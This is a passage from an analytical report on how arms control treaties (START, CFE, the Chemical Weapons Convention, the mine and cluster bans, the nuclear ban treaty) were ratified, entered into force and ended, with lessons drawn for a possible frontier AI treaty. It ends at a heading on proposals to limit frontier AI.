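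The Russian parliament approved START I in November 1992, but said Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan did so by February 1994. Ukraine's parliament approved START I in November 1993 on condition that the country could keep some of the weapons and receive security guarantees. Early in 1994 the United States and Russia promised Ukraine compensation and security assurances, and its parliament dropped the conditions. The parliament approved joining the NPT that November, after further assurances, and START I entered into force on 5 December 1994.

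START II would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles carrying more than one warhead. The two presidents signed it in January 1993, after less than a year of talks, but both legislatures waited for START I to enter into force first. A dispute over the future of the American arms control agency then delayed START II in the Senate for another year.

The Russian parliament's lower house, the Duma, had stronger objections. Russia carried many of its warheads on missiles the treaty banned, and it would have had to build hundreds of new single-warhead missiles just to reach the permitted total. In 1997 the United States tried to meet these concerns by signing a protocol that moved the final deadline for reductions from 2003 to 2007, and by agreeing to seek a START III treaty with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads once START II was in force. The Duma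 still put off the vote after American and British air strikes on Iraq in December 1998, and again during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999.

The Duma finally approved START II in April 2000, at the urging of President Putin. But under the ratification law, the treaty could not enter into force until the United States had also approved the 1997 agreements related to the ABM Treaty. Many Republican senators wanted national missile defences and thought the ABM Treaty, even with amendments, stood in the way. President Clinton expected to lose a vote on the agreements, so he never submitted them. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced that it had withdrawn from START II.

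Both legislatures approved START II, but on different terms. The Duma made the treaty depend on the U.S. Senate approving other, less popular treaties, which required a two-thirds vote in a chamber where the majority party opposed the underlying policy. The conditions on START I were more likely to be met because the republics could meet them in exchange for money and assurances.

### The adapted treaty on conventional forces

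The CFE Treaty of 1990 limited the major non-nuclear weapons of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact between the Atlantic and the Urals. It required detailed data exchanges and on-site inspections, and its parties removed or destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. But it set limits for each bloc, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved soon after the signing. In 1999 the parties signed an agreement in Istanbul to replace the bloc limits with national ones.

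At the same summit, Russia promised to withdraw its troops from Georgia and from Transdniestria, a breakaway region of Moldova. The promise was not part of the adapted treaty, but NATO's members refused to ratify the treaty until Russia kept it. Russian officials replied that the promise was a separate political commitment with no legal bearing on ratification. The adapted treaty needed ratification by every party to the original treaty to enter into force, but only Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan ratified it.

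NATO members' refusal to ratify the adapted CFE treaty hurt both sides. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO in 2004 without any limits on the forces they or their allies could station there, because new states could join the CFE regime only after the adapted treaty entered into force. Russia wanted those limits more than anything else in the agreement. In April 2007 Putin announced a moratorium on complying with the original treaty, partly because NATO members had not ratified the adapted one, and in December Russia formally suspended its participation. NATO members could no longer inspect forces in Russia, and Russian troops stayed in Georgia and Moldova. Russia sent more forces into Georgia in August 2008 and withdrew from the original treaty in November 2023.

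NATO's members withheld ratification as leverage, as the Duma did with START II. This works only if the other side wants the treaty more than what it must give up for it. Russia evidently did not, and the tactic helped to end an earlier treaty that was already working.

A third European agreement, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, almost failed because Russia and Belarus were slow to ratify it. The United States, Canada and 22 European states signed it in March 1992, and the US Senate approved it in August 1993. Russia and Belarus did not ratify it until May 2001, and it entered into force on 1 January 2002. Of the 12 agreements, nine bilateral and three European, nine (75 per cent) entered into force.

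### Why some presidents pay more for ratification

Republican presidents signed seven of the nine treaties with Moscow. Their treaties passed the Senate with at most six votes against, while New START, the only one signed by a Democrat that reached a vote, received 26. To explain this difference, Kreps and colleagues theorize that most senators know less than the president about whether a rival will comply, but can judge a treaty partly by who signed it. In their theory, a signature is more reassuring from a president who dislikes cutting weapons.

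The theory rests on a mathematical model. Suppose a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share *f*. A politician's satisfaction is

(1 − *m*) + *γ* × *m* / (*m* + *f*).

The first term is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of total military effort, which represents its power over the rival, multiplied by *γ*, the weight the politician gives to that power. Hawks have a high *γ* and doves have a low one.

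In an invented example, one country spends 15 per cent and its rival 10 per cent. A treaty would cut each country's spending by three percentage points. If the rival cheats, it keeps spending 10 per cent.

| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (*γ* = 0.9) | 1.39 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Dove (*γ* = 0.4) | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

A hawkish president gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, so senators can infer from the president's signature that the president expects compliance. They learn little about whether the treaty is safe when a dovish president signs it, because a dove would like to spend less on arms even without a treaty and so gains either way.

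Such a president needs someone else to vouch for the treaty, ideally a senator who knows the evidence and is more hawkish than the senator with the deciding vote. But this endorser may dislike the treaty's cuts or want to deny the president a victory, and so can ask for something in return. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. It is usually more spending on weapons that the treaty does not limit, because an unrelated favour would make the endorser's assurance about national security less believable.

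In the model, other senators can trust an endorsement they know the president has bought, because they also see what the president gave for it. An informed hawk would demand much more to endorse a treaty that the rival was going to break, so a moderate demand is evidence that the treaty is safe. Without such deals, a dovish president would have to choose between smaller cuts that the hawk would accept and deeper cuts that the Senate might reject.

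Kreps and colleagues test the theory on two pairs of agreements. Nixon won support for the first SALT agreements from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, by promising a new submarine and a new bomber. His adviser Henry Kissinger later said these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway". Carter had more trouble with SALT II. The Democratic senator Sam Nunn, whom colleagues trusted on military matters, asked for the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter had requested 3 per cent and resisted for months before announcing an increase of about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979, two weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

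The second pair is SORT and New START. SORT limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads and had no verification rules of its own. Democrats controlled the Senate when Bush signed it, and Senator John Kerry called it flimsy, but it passed by 95 votes to none. New START set a lower limit of 1,550 warheads, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, so by some counts SORT cut deeper. New START also allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Only 32 per cent of the Republican senators who voted on New START supported it.

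President Obama sought Senate approval for New START mainly by offering to fund nuclear weapons programmes. When he submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise them. In November, after Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defences. His officials had contacted the Republican senator Jon Kyl at least 30 times in 15 months, but Kyl still withdrew his support in November. Another Republican senator, Bob Corker, then endorsed the treaty with the same package, as did several former Republican secretaries of state. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December with six votes more than it needed.

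The $85 billion overstates Obama's concession, because he agreed that the arsenal needed some modernising and would have spent part of the money anyway. The comparisons are also imperfect, because Russia invaded Georgia between the two later treaties, which gave senators a new reason for doubt, and Carter faced a far more hostile Soviet Union than Nixon did. With only four cases, we cannot separate the effect of a president's reputation from the effects of such differences. But the records of the bargaining show directly that senators demanded military spending in return for their support and that presidents agreed to it.

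These payments partly offset the restraint a treaty achieves. A president who needed hawkish endorsers for a frontier AI treaty might have to promise more spending on whatever the treaty left unrestricted, which could include military uses of AI.

### Elections and polarization

*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control*, a 2019 article, instead argues that elections and polarization best explain the opposition to New START, based on historical evidence and estimates of senators' ideological positions. Obama scheduled the vote after the midterm elections but before the new Congress met. On this account, the timing made it politically safe enough for a few moderate Republicans to break with their party.

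The two explanations are hard to tell apart. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a senator who gains politically from a president's defeat behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator without that motive. Polarization raises the premium in their theory too. In 2010 the extra money and the end of the election campaign came within weeks of each other, so it is impossible to tell from the vote which mattered more.

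Other cases provide a little more evidence. Nunn belonged to Carter's own party and had no partisan reason to defeat SALT II, but he demanded concessions in return for his support, which supports the idea of a premium. The Republican leader Howard Baker fits the electoral account better. White House staff thought his plans to run for president in 1980 would shape his position, and he came out against the treaty in June 1979. SORT counts against polarization as a complete explanation, because Democrats could have embarrassed Bush by opposing it and none did. Both motives probably played a part, and both make approval harder as the parties move apart.

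### How the treaties in force ended

Of the seven treaties that entered into force, only the two on underground explosions still apply. The United States withdrew from two others, two expired, and New START replaced SORT.

Both withdrawals took effect six months after the United States gave notice. Bush gave notice on the ABM Treaty in December 2001 because he wanted missile defences that it prohibited. His administration had first asked Russia to set the treaty aside jointly, but Russia preferred to amend it, reportedly on condition that Russia could judge whether each American test was allowed. The INF Treaty ended over an alleged violation. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia first denied that the missile existed, later denied that it had that range, and accused the United States of building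 launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. After five years of fruitless meetings, the United States gave notice in February 2019.

A treaty could expire before its successor was in force, even when both sides wanted a successor. START I ended in December 2009 while negotiators were still working on New START, which entered into force 14 months later. New START was due to expire in February 2021, and the two governments extended it two days before the deadline. Its terms allowed only one extension, of up to five years.

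New START had stopped working normally well before it expired. Both countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, though Russia said it would keep to the limits on weapons. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid because the treaty had no provision for suspension, but it stopped sending its own data in response. At the end of 2023 American intelligence still judged that Russia was within the limits, though with less confidence than inspections would have given. Meanwhile, Russia declined an American proposal for talks on a successor treaty.

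### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no agreed limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals. Putin had offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Russian state news site Vesti (2026). Washington did not take up the offer and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, as Kommersant reported in August. The two sides reportedly had an informal understanding that neither would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a future deal. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described this as a handshake. Formal negotiations had not begun by the end of those six months.

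DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in late September that US-Russia arms control talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time. The record supports his view that they would be slow. New START took about a year to negotiate even though it reused much of START I, and a treaty with China would have no earlier text to build on.

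The presidents of the United States, Russia and China held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The statement also gave no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations, as reported in Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

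The main obstacle to a three-way treaty is the difference in arsenal size. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks but* (2026). Equal limits would let China build up, and a freeze would lock in its disadvantage. Trump said the Chinese had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons if China stopped its build-up, and that this would be hard for him. There may be an opening, because Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins any talks.

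Any treaty from such talks would also test the theory of Kreps and colleagues. Nixon and Bush both signed agreements when Democrats controlled the Senate, and the Senate approved them almost unanimously because senators believed that a hawk would not concede too much. Trump is also a Republican, and his party lost control of Congress in November 2026. But Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin a betrayal of the United States, so senators might not trust Trump as they trusted Nixon and Bush.

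## Weapons treaties open to all states

Most treaties open to all states can take effect without the United States or Russia, and four weapons treaties have done so since 1999. Both countries joined four earlier treaties, on biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the table below, the third column gives the number of months from opening for signature to entry into force, and the last three columns give the year each country ratified or acceded.

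| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Months | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | US, Soviet Union and UK | 2 | 1963 | 1963 | Never |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The same three and 40 others | 20 | 1970 | 1970 | 1992 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 22, including the same three | 35 | 1975 | 1975 | 1984 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | 51 | 1997 | 1997 | 1997 |
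| Mine Ban Convention | Any 40 | 15 | Never | Never | Never |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Any 30 | 20 | Never | Never | Never |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Any 50 | 19 | Never | Never | 2020 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 | 40 | Never | Never | Never |

The United Kingdom has joined all of these except the nuclear ban. France has joined all except the nuclear ban and the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

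### Treaties that named three great powers

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention could not enter into force until the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had ratified them.

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks in July 1963. The US Senate approved it that September by 80 votes to 19, after President Kennedy had assured the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the United States would keep testing underground and stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. The treaty needed no inspectors, because each side could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's territory. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and neither ever joined.

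The NPT took longer, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia seven weeks after the treaty opened for signature and the US Senate then postponed its vote. The Senate approved the treaty in March 1969 by 83 votes to 15. The United States and the Soviet Union coordinated the remaining steps, completing their domestic procedures on the same day in November 1969 and depositing their instruments of ratification together on 5 March 1970, when the treaty entered into force.

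A dispute over chemicals used in the Vietnam War delayed Senate approval of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Senate wanted to consider the convention alongside the 1925 protocol against poison gas, but senators and the White House disagreed about whether that protocol covered the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using. President Ford settled the dispute by renouncing most first use of both in war. The Senate approved the two agreements unanimously in December 1974, and the three required parties deposited their instruments of ratification for the convention on 26 March 1975.

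For each of these treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union deposited their instruments of ratification on the same day. The entry-into-force clause protected each from being bound alone, and the joint deposit spared both governments the political risk of going first. The comprehensive test ban lists 44 states that must ratify it, which is too many to coordinate this way easily.

China acceded to the NPT almost 24 years after the treaty opened for signature, and to the Biological Weapons Convention after more than 12. The government in Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations only in 1971 and had no part in negotiating either treaty. It helped to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and ratified it in a little over four years.

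### How a deadline moved the Senate in 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons. Under Article XXI, it would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. The 65 ratifications could come from any states, even if none of them owned chemical weapons. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles according to the Congressional Research Service, were among the 130 states that signed in Paris in January 1993.

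President George H. W. Bush's administration signed the convention a week before he left office, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate in November 1993. The Senate held hearings in 1994 but did not vote. Republicans then won control of the Senate. Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held the convention back during a dispute over his plan to merge several foreign policy agencies into the State Department. The committee approved it 13 to 5 in April 1996, and Senate leaders scheduled a vote for September. Just before the vote, Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the convention. The Clinton administration expected to lose and asked for a postponement.

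Meanwhile, other governments kept ratifying the convention, though more slowly than the negotiators had hoped. Many first had to pass laws letting inspectors into private chemical plants, and some were waiting to see what the United States and Russia would do. Germany ratified in 1994, France and Japan in 1995, and the United Kingdom and India in 1996. Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, five days before the American presidential election. This meant the convention would enter into force on 29 April 1997 whether or not the US Senate approved it.

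Missing that date would have had practical consequences. Only members could vote at the first conference in The Hague in May or sit on the executive council, and the new inspectorate would hire only their nationals. Members would also have to restrict trade in certain chemicals with nonmembers. The American chemical industry, which supported ratification, estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

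The deadline changed what a vote against the convention would achieve. In September 1996, a senator could still hope that the convention would never take effect if the United States stayed out. By the following spring, it was going to take effect whether or not the United States joined. Staying out would not have preserved much of the American arsenal either, because a 1985 law already required the United States to destroy most of its chemical weapons.

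The administration and Helms agreed on 28 conditions to attach to the Senate's approval, and Clinton accepted much of the agency merger that Helms wanted. Helms insisted on five more conditions. One would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify, and another for several hostile states. The Senate voted to remove all five. On 24 April it approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, with all 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans in favour. The United States and China both deposited their instruments of ratification the next day, four days before the deadline.

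The deadline seems to have prompted other governments to ratify too. In the 45 months before Hungary's deposit, about 1.4 states had ratified per month. In the next six months, 22 more ratified, or almost four per month, which brought the number of original parties to 87. Pakistan, Iran and Russia followed within nine days of one another in late October and early November 1997.

The deadline probably explains the timing of the Senate's vote better than its result. The convention had other advantages that the comprehensive test ban lacked two years later, including support from the affected industry and the signature of a Republican administration. Still, the same Senate leaders who had let the matter drop in September 1996 settled it in April 1997, and the clearest change in between was that further delay would leave the United States outside a convention already in force. The Senate faced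 no similar pressure over the test-ban treaty, because that treaty could not enter into force without the United States.

Such a deadline also carries a risk. If the Senate had voted no, the convention would have taken effect without either the United States or Russia, the two largest holders of chemical weapons. The Duma, which worried about the cost of destroying Russia's stockpile, would have had a good reason to keep waiting.

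### Bans that went ahead without the main military powers

The campaigners and governments behind the Mine Ban Convention accepted that risk from the start. UN talks on landmines had produced only modest limits because they required consensus and some of the heaviest users of mines would not accept a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how a coalition of small and middle powers then worked with campaign groups outside the UN's disarmament forums. The convention allows no reservations, and the United States, which wanted to keep mines on the Korean peninsula, stayed out.

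On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Convention, which entered into force on 1 March 1999. The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty both took less time to enter into force, but no arms treaty open to all states has been faster since 1967. Global Rift repeats an incorrect claim by Canada's Library of Parliament that no multilateral arms treaty had ever entered into force faster.

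All 133 states that signed the Mine Ban Convention have ratified it, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). The last was the Marshall Islands, in March 2025, more than 27 years after signing. Another 33 states joined by accession. The five states with the largest known mine stockpiles (Russia, Pakistan, India, China and the United States) never signed, so the usual ratification rate, which counts only signatories, leaves them out.

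Governments used the same method for the Convention on Cluster Munitions. These weapons scatter small bomblets over a wide area, many of which don't explode until someone disturbs them. Norway started the talks outside the UN, and the convention opened for signature in December 2008.

The Arms Trade Treaty was negotiated at the UN under a consensus rule, which allowed Iran, North Korea and Syria to block it in March 2013. Its supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, as Australia had done with the comprehensive test ban in 1996. Only those three states voted against it, but Russia, China and India abstained. The United States signed that September and renounced its signature in 2019. China acceded in 2020, which shows that a major exporter can join such a treaty after it has entered into force.

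No nuclear-armed state took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify it in October 2020, and it entered into force 90 days later.

### A stricter measure of success

All eight treaties are in force, a success rate of 100 per cent if entry into force is the only measure. By that measure, a nuclear weapons ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined counts the same as a chemical weapons ban that binds every major possessor.

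A stricter measure would count a treaty as a success only if it is in force and binds the states that together held more than half of the world's stock of the weapon when the treaty opened for signature. The date matters because a treaty can change the stock. Members of the Mine Ban Convention have destroyed more than 55 million mines, which is why they hold only a small share of those that remain. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023, so no declared stock remains.

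| Treaty | Share held by states that joined | Meets the stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nearly all nuclear weapons | Yes, after 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nearly all nuclear weapons | Yes, after 20 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unknown, but probably most | Probably, after 35 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | More than nine tenths | Yes, after 59 months |
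| Mine Ban Convention | Between a quarter and a half | Doubtful |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Probably a minority | No |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Less than half of arms exports | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | None | No |

The Chemical Weapons Convention met the stricter measure seven months after it entered into force on 29 April 1997. States eventually declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under it, including about 40,000 tonnes held by Russia and about 28,000 by the United States. Russia was not yet a party when the convention entered into force, so the parties held only about two fifths of the total. They held more than half once the convention became binding on Russia that December.

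The Mine Ban Convention is hard to classify because the size of China's original stock of mines is uncertain. In 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines estimated that states outside the convention held about 160 million mines, and it once put China's stock at 110 million. In 2014 China said it had fewer than five million. The states that joined the convention had owned roughly a quarter of the world's mines if the old estimate was right, or about half if China's later figure is closer to what it had all along. Members have since destroyed most of their mines, and states outside the convention now hold more than nine tenths of those left, just under 50 million compared with the 3.6 million that Greece and Ukraine still have to destroy.

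Cluster munitions are a clearer case. The United States had more than five million of them when the convention opened for signature, while the convention's members have destroyed over a million, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. For the Arms Trade Treaty, the relevant measure is share of exports. The United States and Russia supplied more than half of the world's major arms exports in the five years before the treaty opened.

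For a treaty like the NPT, the measure should cover the states whose behaviour the treaty restricts, rather than those that already have the weapons. The NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and places its main restrictions on everyone else, so the largest holders had the least to give up. The treaty most needed to change the conduct of states that might build a first bomb. Most of them joined, some after many years, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did. North Korea joined and then announced its withdrawal twice. According to SIPRI, it suspended the first withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it was due to take effect, and declared the second "immediate" in January 2003. The other parties still disagree about North Korea's status.

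Nor does the measure say anything about compliance. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly expanding its biological weapons programme.

These eight treaties were chosen to illustrate a contrast, not sampled at random, so the three or four successes among them should not be read as a base rate. Only three of the eight bind both the United States and China, as a frontier AI treaty would have to. China's isolation before 1971 partly explains its delay in joining the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to a treaty that China helps to write.

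### How quickly states joined

Supporters of the nuclear ban often compare its growth with that of older treaties. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* plots ratifications and accessions over the first ten years of the nuclear ban, the NPT, the comprehensive test ban and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The nuclear ban fell behind the other four about three and a half years after it opened for signature. It sped up again after the COVID-19 pandemic and has since grown at much the same pace as the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention did at the same stage, though from a smaller total.

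The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) had 74 parties at the end of 2025, eight years and three months after it opened for signature. The Chemical Weapons Convention had 87 parties after half that time. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had 93 ratifications in less than six years, though it is still not in force. The TPNW has grown slowly of late. Only Ghana ratified it in 2025, and Norwegian People's Aid's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 101 parties and signatories in November 2026, two more than at the end of 2025.

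Norwegian People's Aid takes the similar membership curves as a reminder that the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention also needed years to gain their present authority. The comparison is fair for the number of members, but the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to both of those treaties from the day they entered into force, so later members joined treaties that already covered the largest arsenals. All the growth of the nuclear ban so far has come from states without nuclear weapons.

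### The case for starting with willing states

Supporters of these bans say the stricter measure doesn't test what they set out to do. They knew that the main military powers would not join at first. They planned to write a complete ban, apply it to the states that accepted it, and let the resulting stigma change the behaviour of the rest. Insisting that the United States, Russia and China join might have led to a weaker treaty or none.

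Landmines provide the best evidence for this view. Members have removed most of the mines they owned, and Global Rift reports that the number of states with land contaminated by anti-personnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. At least nine non-members, including China, India, Russia and the United States, also formally stopped exporting these mines at some point. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which began monitoring in 1999, conclusively documented no transfers between states until the United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that American forces used such mines only once in the decades after the convention was signed, in Afghanistan in 2002.

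The convention does not fully explain the restraint on anti-personnel mines. The American export moratorium dates from 1992, five years before states signed the ban, and some armies already thought the mines had limited value. Myanmar's armed forces have used them every year since monitoring began. Even so, although the main powers did not join the treaty, most of them held back for a long period after it.

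There is no comparable evidence for the nuclear ban. The number of warheads available for military use rose from 9,272 in 2017, when states adopted the treaty, to 9,745 at the start of 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states still vote against the treaty at the UN, as do 31 of the 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. The number of states opposing the treaty did not fall in 2025. Norwegian People's Aid argues, however, that each new member adds to the political pressure for disarmament.

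The difference has much to do with where the danger comes from. A country that destroys its mines and clears its fields protects its own farmers and children even if Russia does neither. A country without nuclear weapons gains much less from banning them at home, because the danger comes from other countries' arsenals. A limit on frontier AI would resemble the nuclear case if the danger came mainly from systems built in the United States and China. Other states could then ban such systems at home and remain almost as exposed as before.

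### Withdrawals since 2025

War in Europe has tested whether states will keep to these bans when a dangerous neighbour has not joined them. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025. Its parliament had voted to leave the previous July, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions*, and the government gave the required six months' notice that autumn. It was the first state to leave the convention, and the ICRC said that no state had denounced a global humanitarian treaty before. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Vanuatu has since joined as the 112th party, according to the convention's *Third Review Conference Presidency Welcomes Vanuatu to the CCM* (2026).

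Five states then left the Mine Ban Convention, the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. The convention had 166 parties before these exits and now has 162, so at least one other state must have joined.

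The five states that left the Ottawa Convention all border Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, only Norway remains in the convention. The four governments that first recommended leaving said in March 2025 that the military threat to them had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will produce mines again. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that his country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026).

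Military need does not fully explain these decisions. The commander of Latvia's armed forces said in January 2024 that more modern weapons could do the same job, and Estonia's commander said in December 2024 that his country did not need to leave the treaty. When Finland's prime minister announced the plan to withdraw, he said the country faced no immediate military threat. The military advice in Latvia and Estonia may have changed within months, or the governments may have mainly wanted to show Moscow their resolve.

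Ukraine, which had ratified the convention in 2005, could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is engaged in an armed conflict. Instead, it told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention's operation. Ukraine argued that it had joined in reliance on the security assurances it received in 1994, and that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed those circumstances. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines answers that the convention bans mines "under any circumstances", including war. At their meeting that December, the parties affirmed that the convention does not allow suspension.

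States outside the treaties have also become less restrained. Abramson reports that in December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would remove geographical limits on American forces' use of mines. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users of cluster munitions. None of these states belongs to the convention.

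Six withdrawals are few compared with the combined membership of the two conventions, and the countries that left had kept to the mine ban for about 13 to 22 years. But the withdrawals are concentrated among the members most exposed to a powerful non-member. The stricter measure would have pointed to this danger, because when a major military power stays out of a ban, neighbours that join must give up a weapon it keeps.

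## The first AI treaties and drafts, and how they would enter into force

States have signed one binding treaty devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It is not in force, and it would not limit the development of frontier AI. The most detailed texts that would limit it are drafts by private researchers, and they do not state which ratifications would bring them into force.

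### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, began work on the convention in 2019. Non-members including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part, but China did not. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. According to Eunews (2024), it enters into force after a three-month waiting period once any five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, so no particular state has to join.

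On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The European Parliament approved the convention on 11 March 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May, 20 months after signing. The EU's ratification applies across the territory of its 27 member states but counts only once. To enter into force, the convention needs four more ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, a group that does not include the EU. Those three will probably have to come from the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed for themselves, none of which is in the EU.

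The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after the waiting period ends, so even if the four missing ratifications had arrived on 24 October 2026, it would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027. That is almost 29 months after it opened for signature, compared with a median of about 19 months for universal security treaties. A treaty that starts slowly can still be widely ratified. The organisation's data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force only in 1985, but all 46 members have since ratified it.

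The United States signed the AI convention on the day it opened for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database still lists the country as a signatory, with no ratification and no renunciation. This listing is weak evidence of what Washington now intends, because official lists can keep a signature after a government has disowned it, as the UN's list did for the Rome Statute.

The convention places few obligations on AI developers and sets no limit on how large or capable a model a company may train. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), governments must apply principles such as transparency and accountability to their own use of AI. Each party can apply the same principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will rely on its existing AI Act. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security,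 and it does not cover national defence. Research and development on unreleased systems is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

These exemptions make the convention weak evidence about a frontier AI treaty. If governments take more than two years to ratify a treaty that requires so little of them, they might take longer over one that restrained their leading companies. But low stakes can also cause delay. Kelley and Pevehouse's work on the Senate suggests that politicians put off treaties from which they gain little. By contrast, the great powers brought the Partial Test Ban Treaty into force in 66 days. The convention is better evidence of how long the earlier stages can take, since governments spent five years preparing and negotiating it before anyone could sign.

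### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent even longer discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and still have no treaty to sign. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

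The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it, so each can block an agreement there. Supporters of a ban could move the talks elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the main military powers might then stay out.

The success rates calculated so far exclude these talks because states have not yet had a text to sign or reject. If the experts finished on time with a binding treaty, states signed it at once, and it entered into force at the median pace for universal treaties, it would take effect in mid-2030, almost 17 years after the discussions began.

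### Proposals to limit frontier AI

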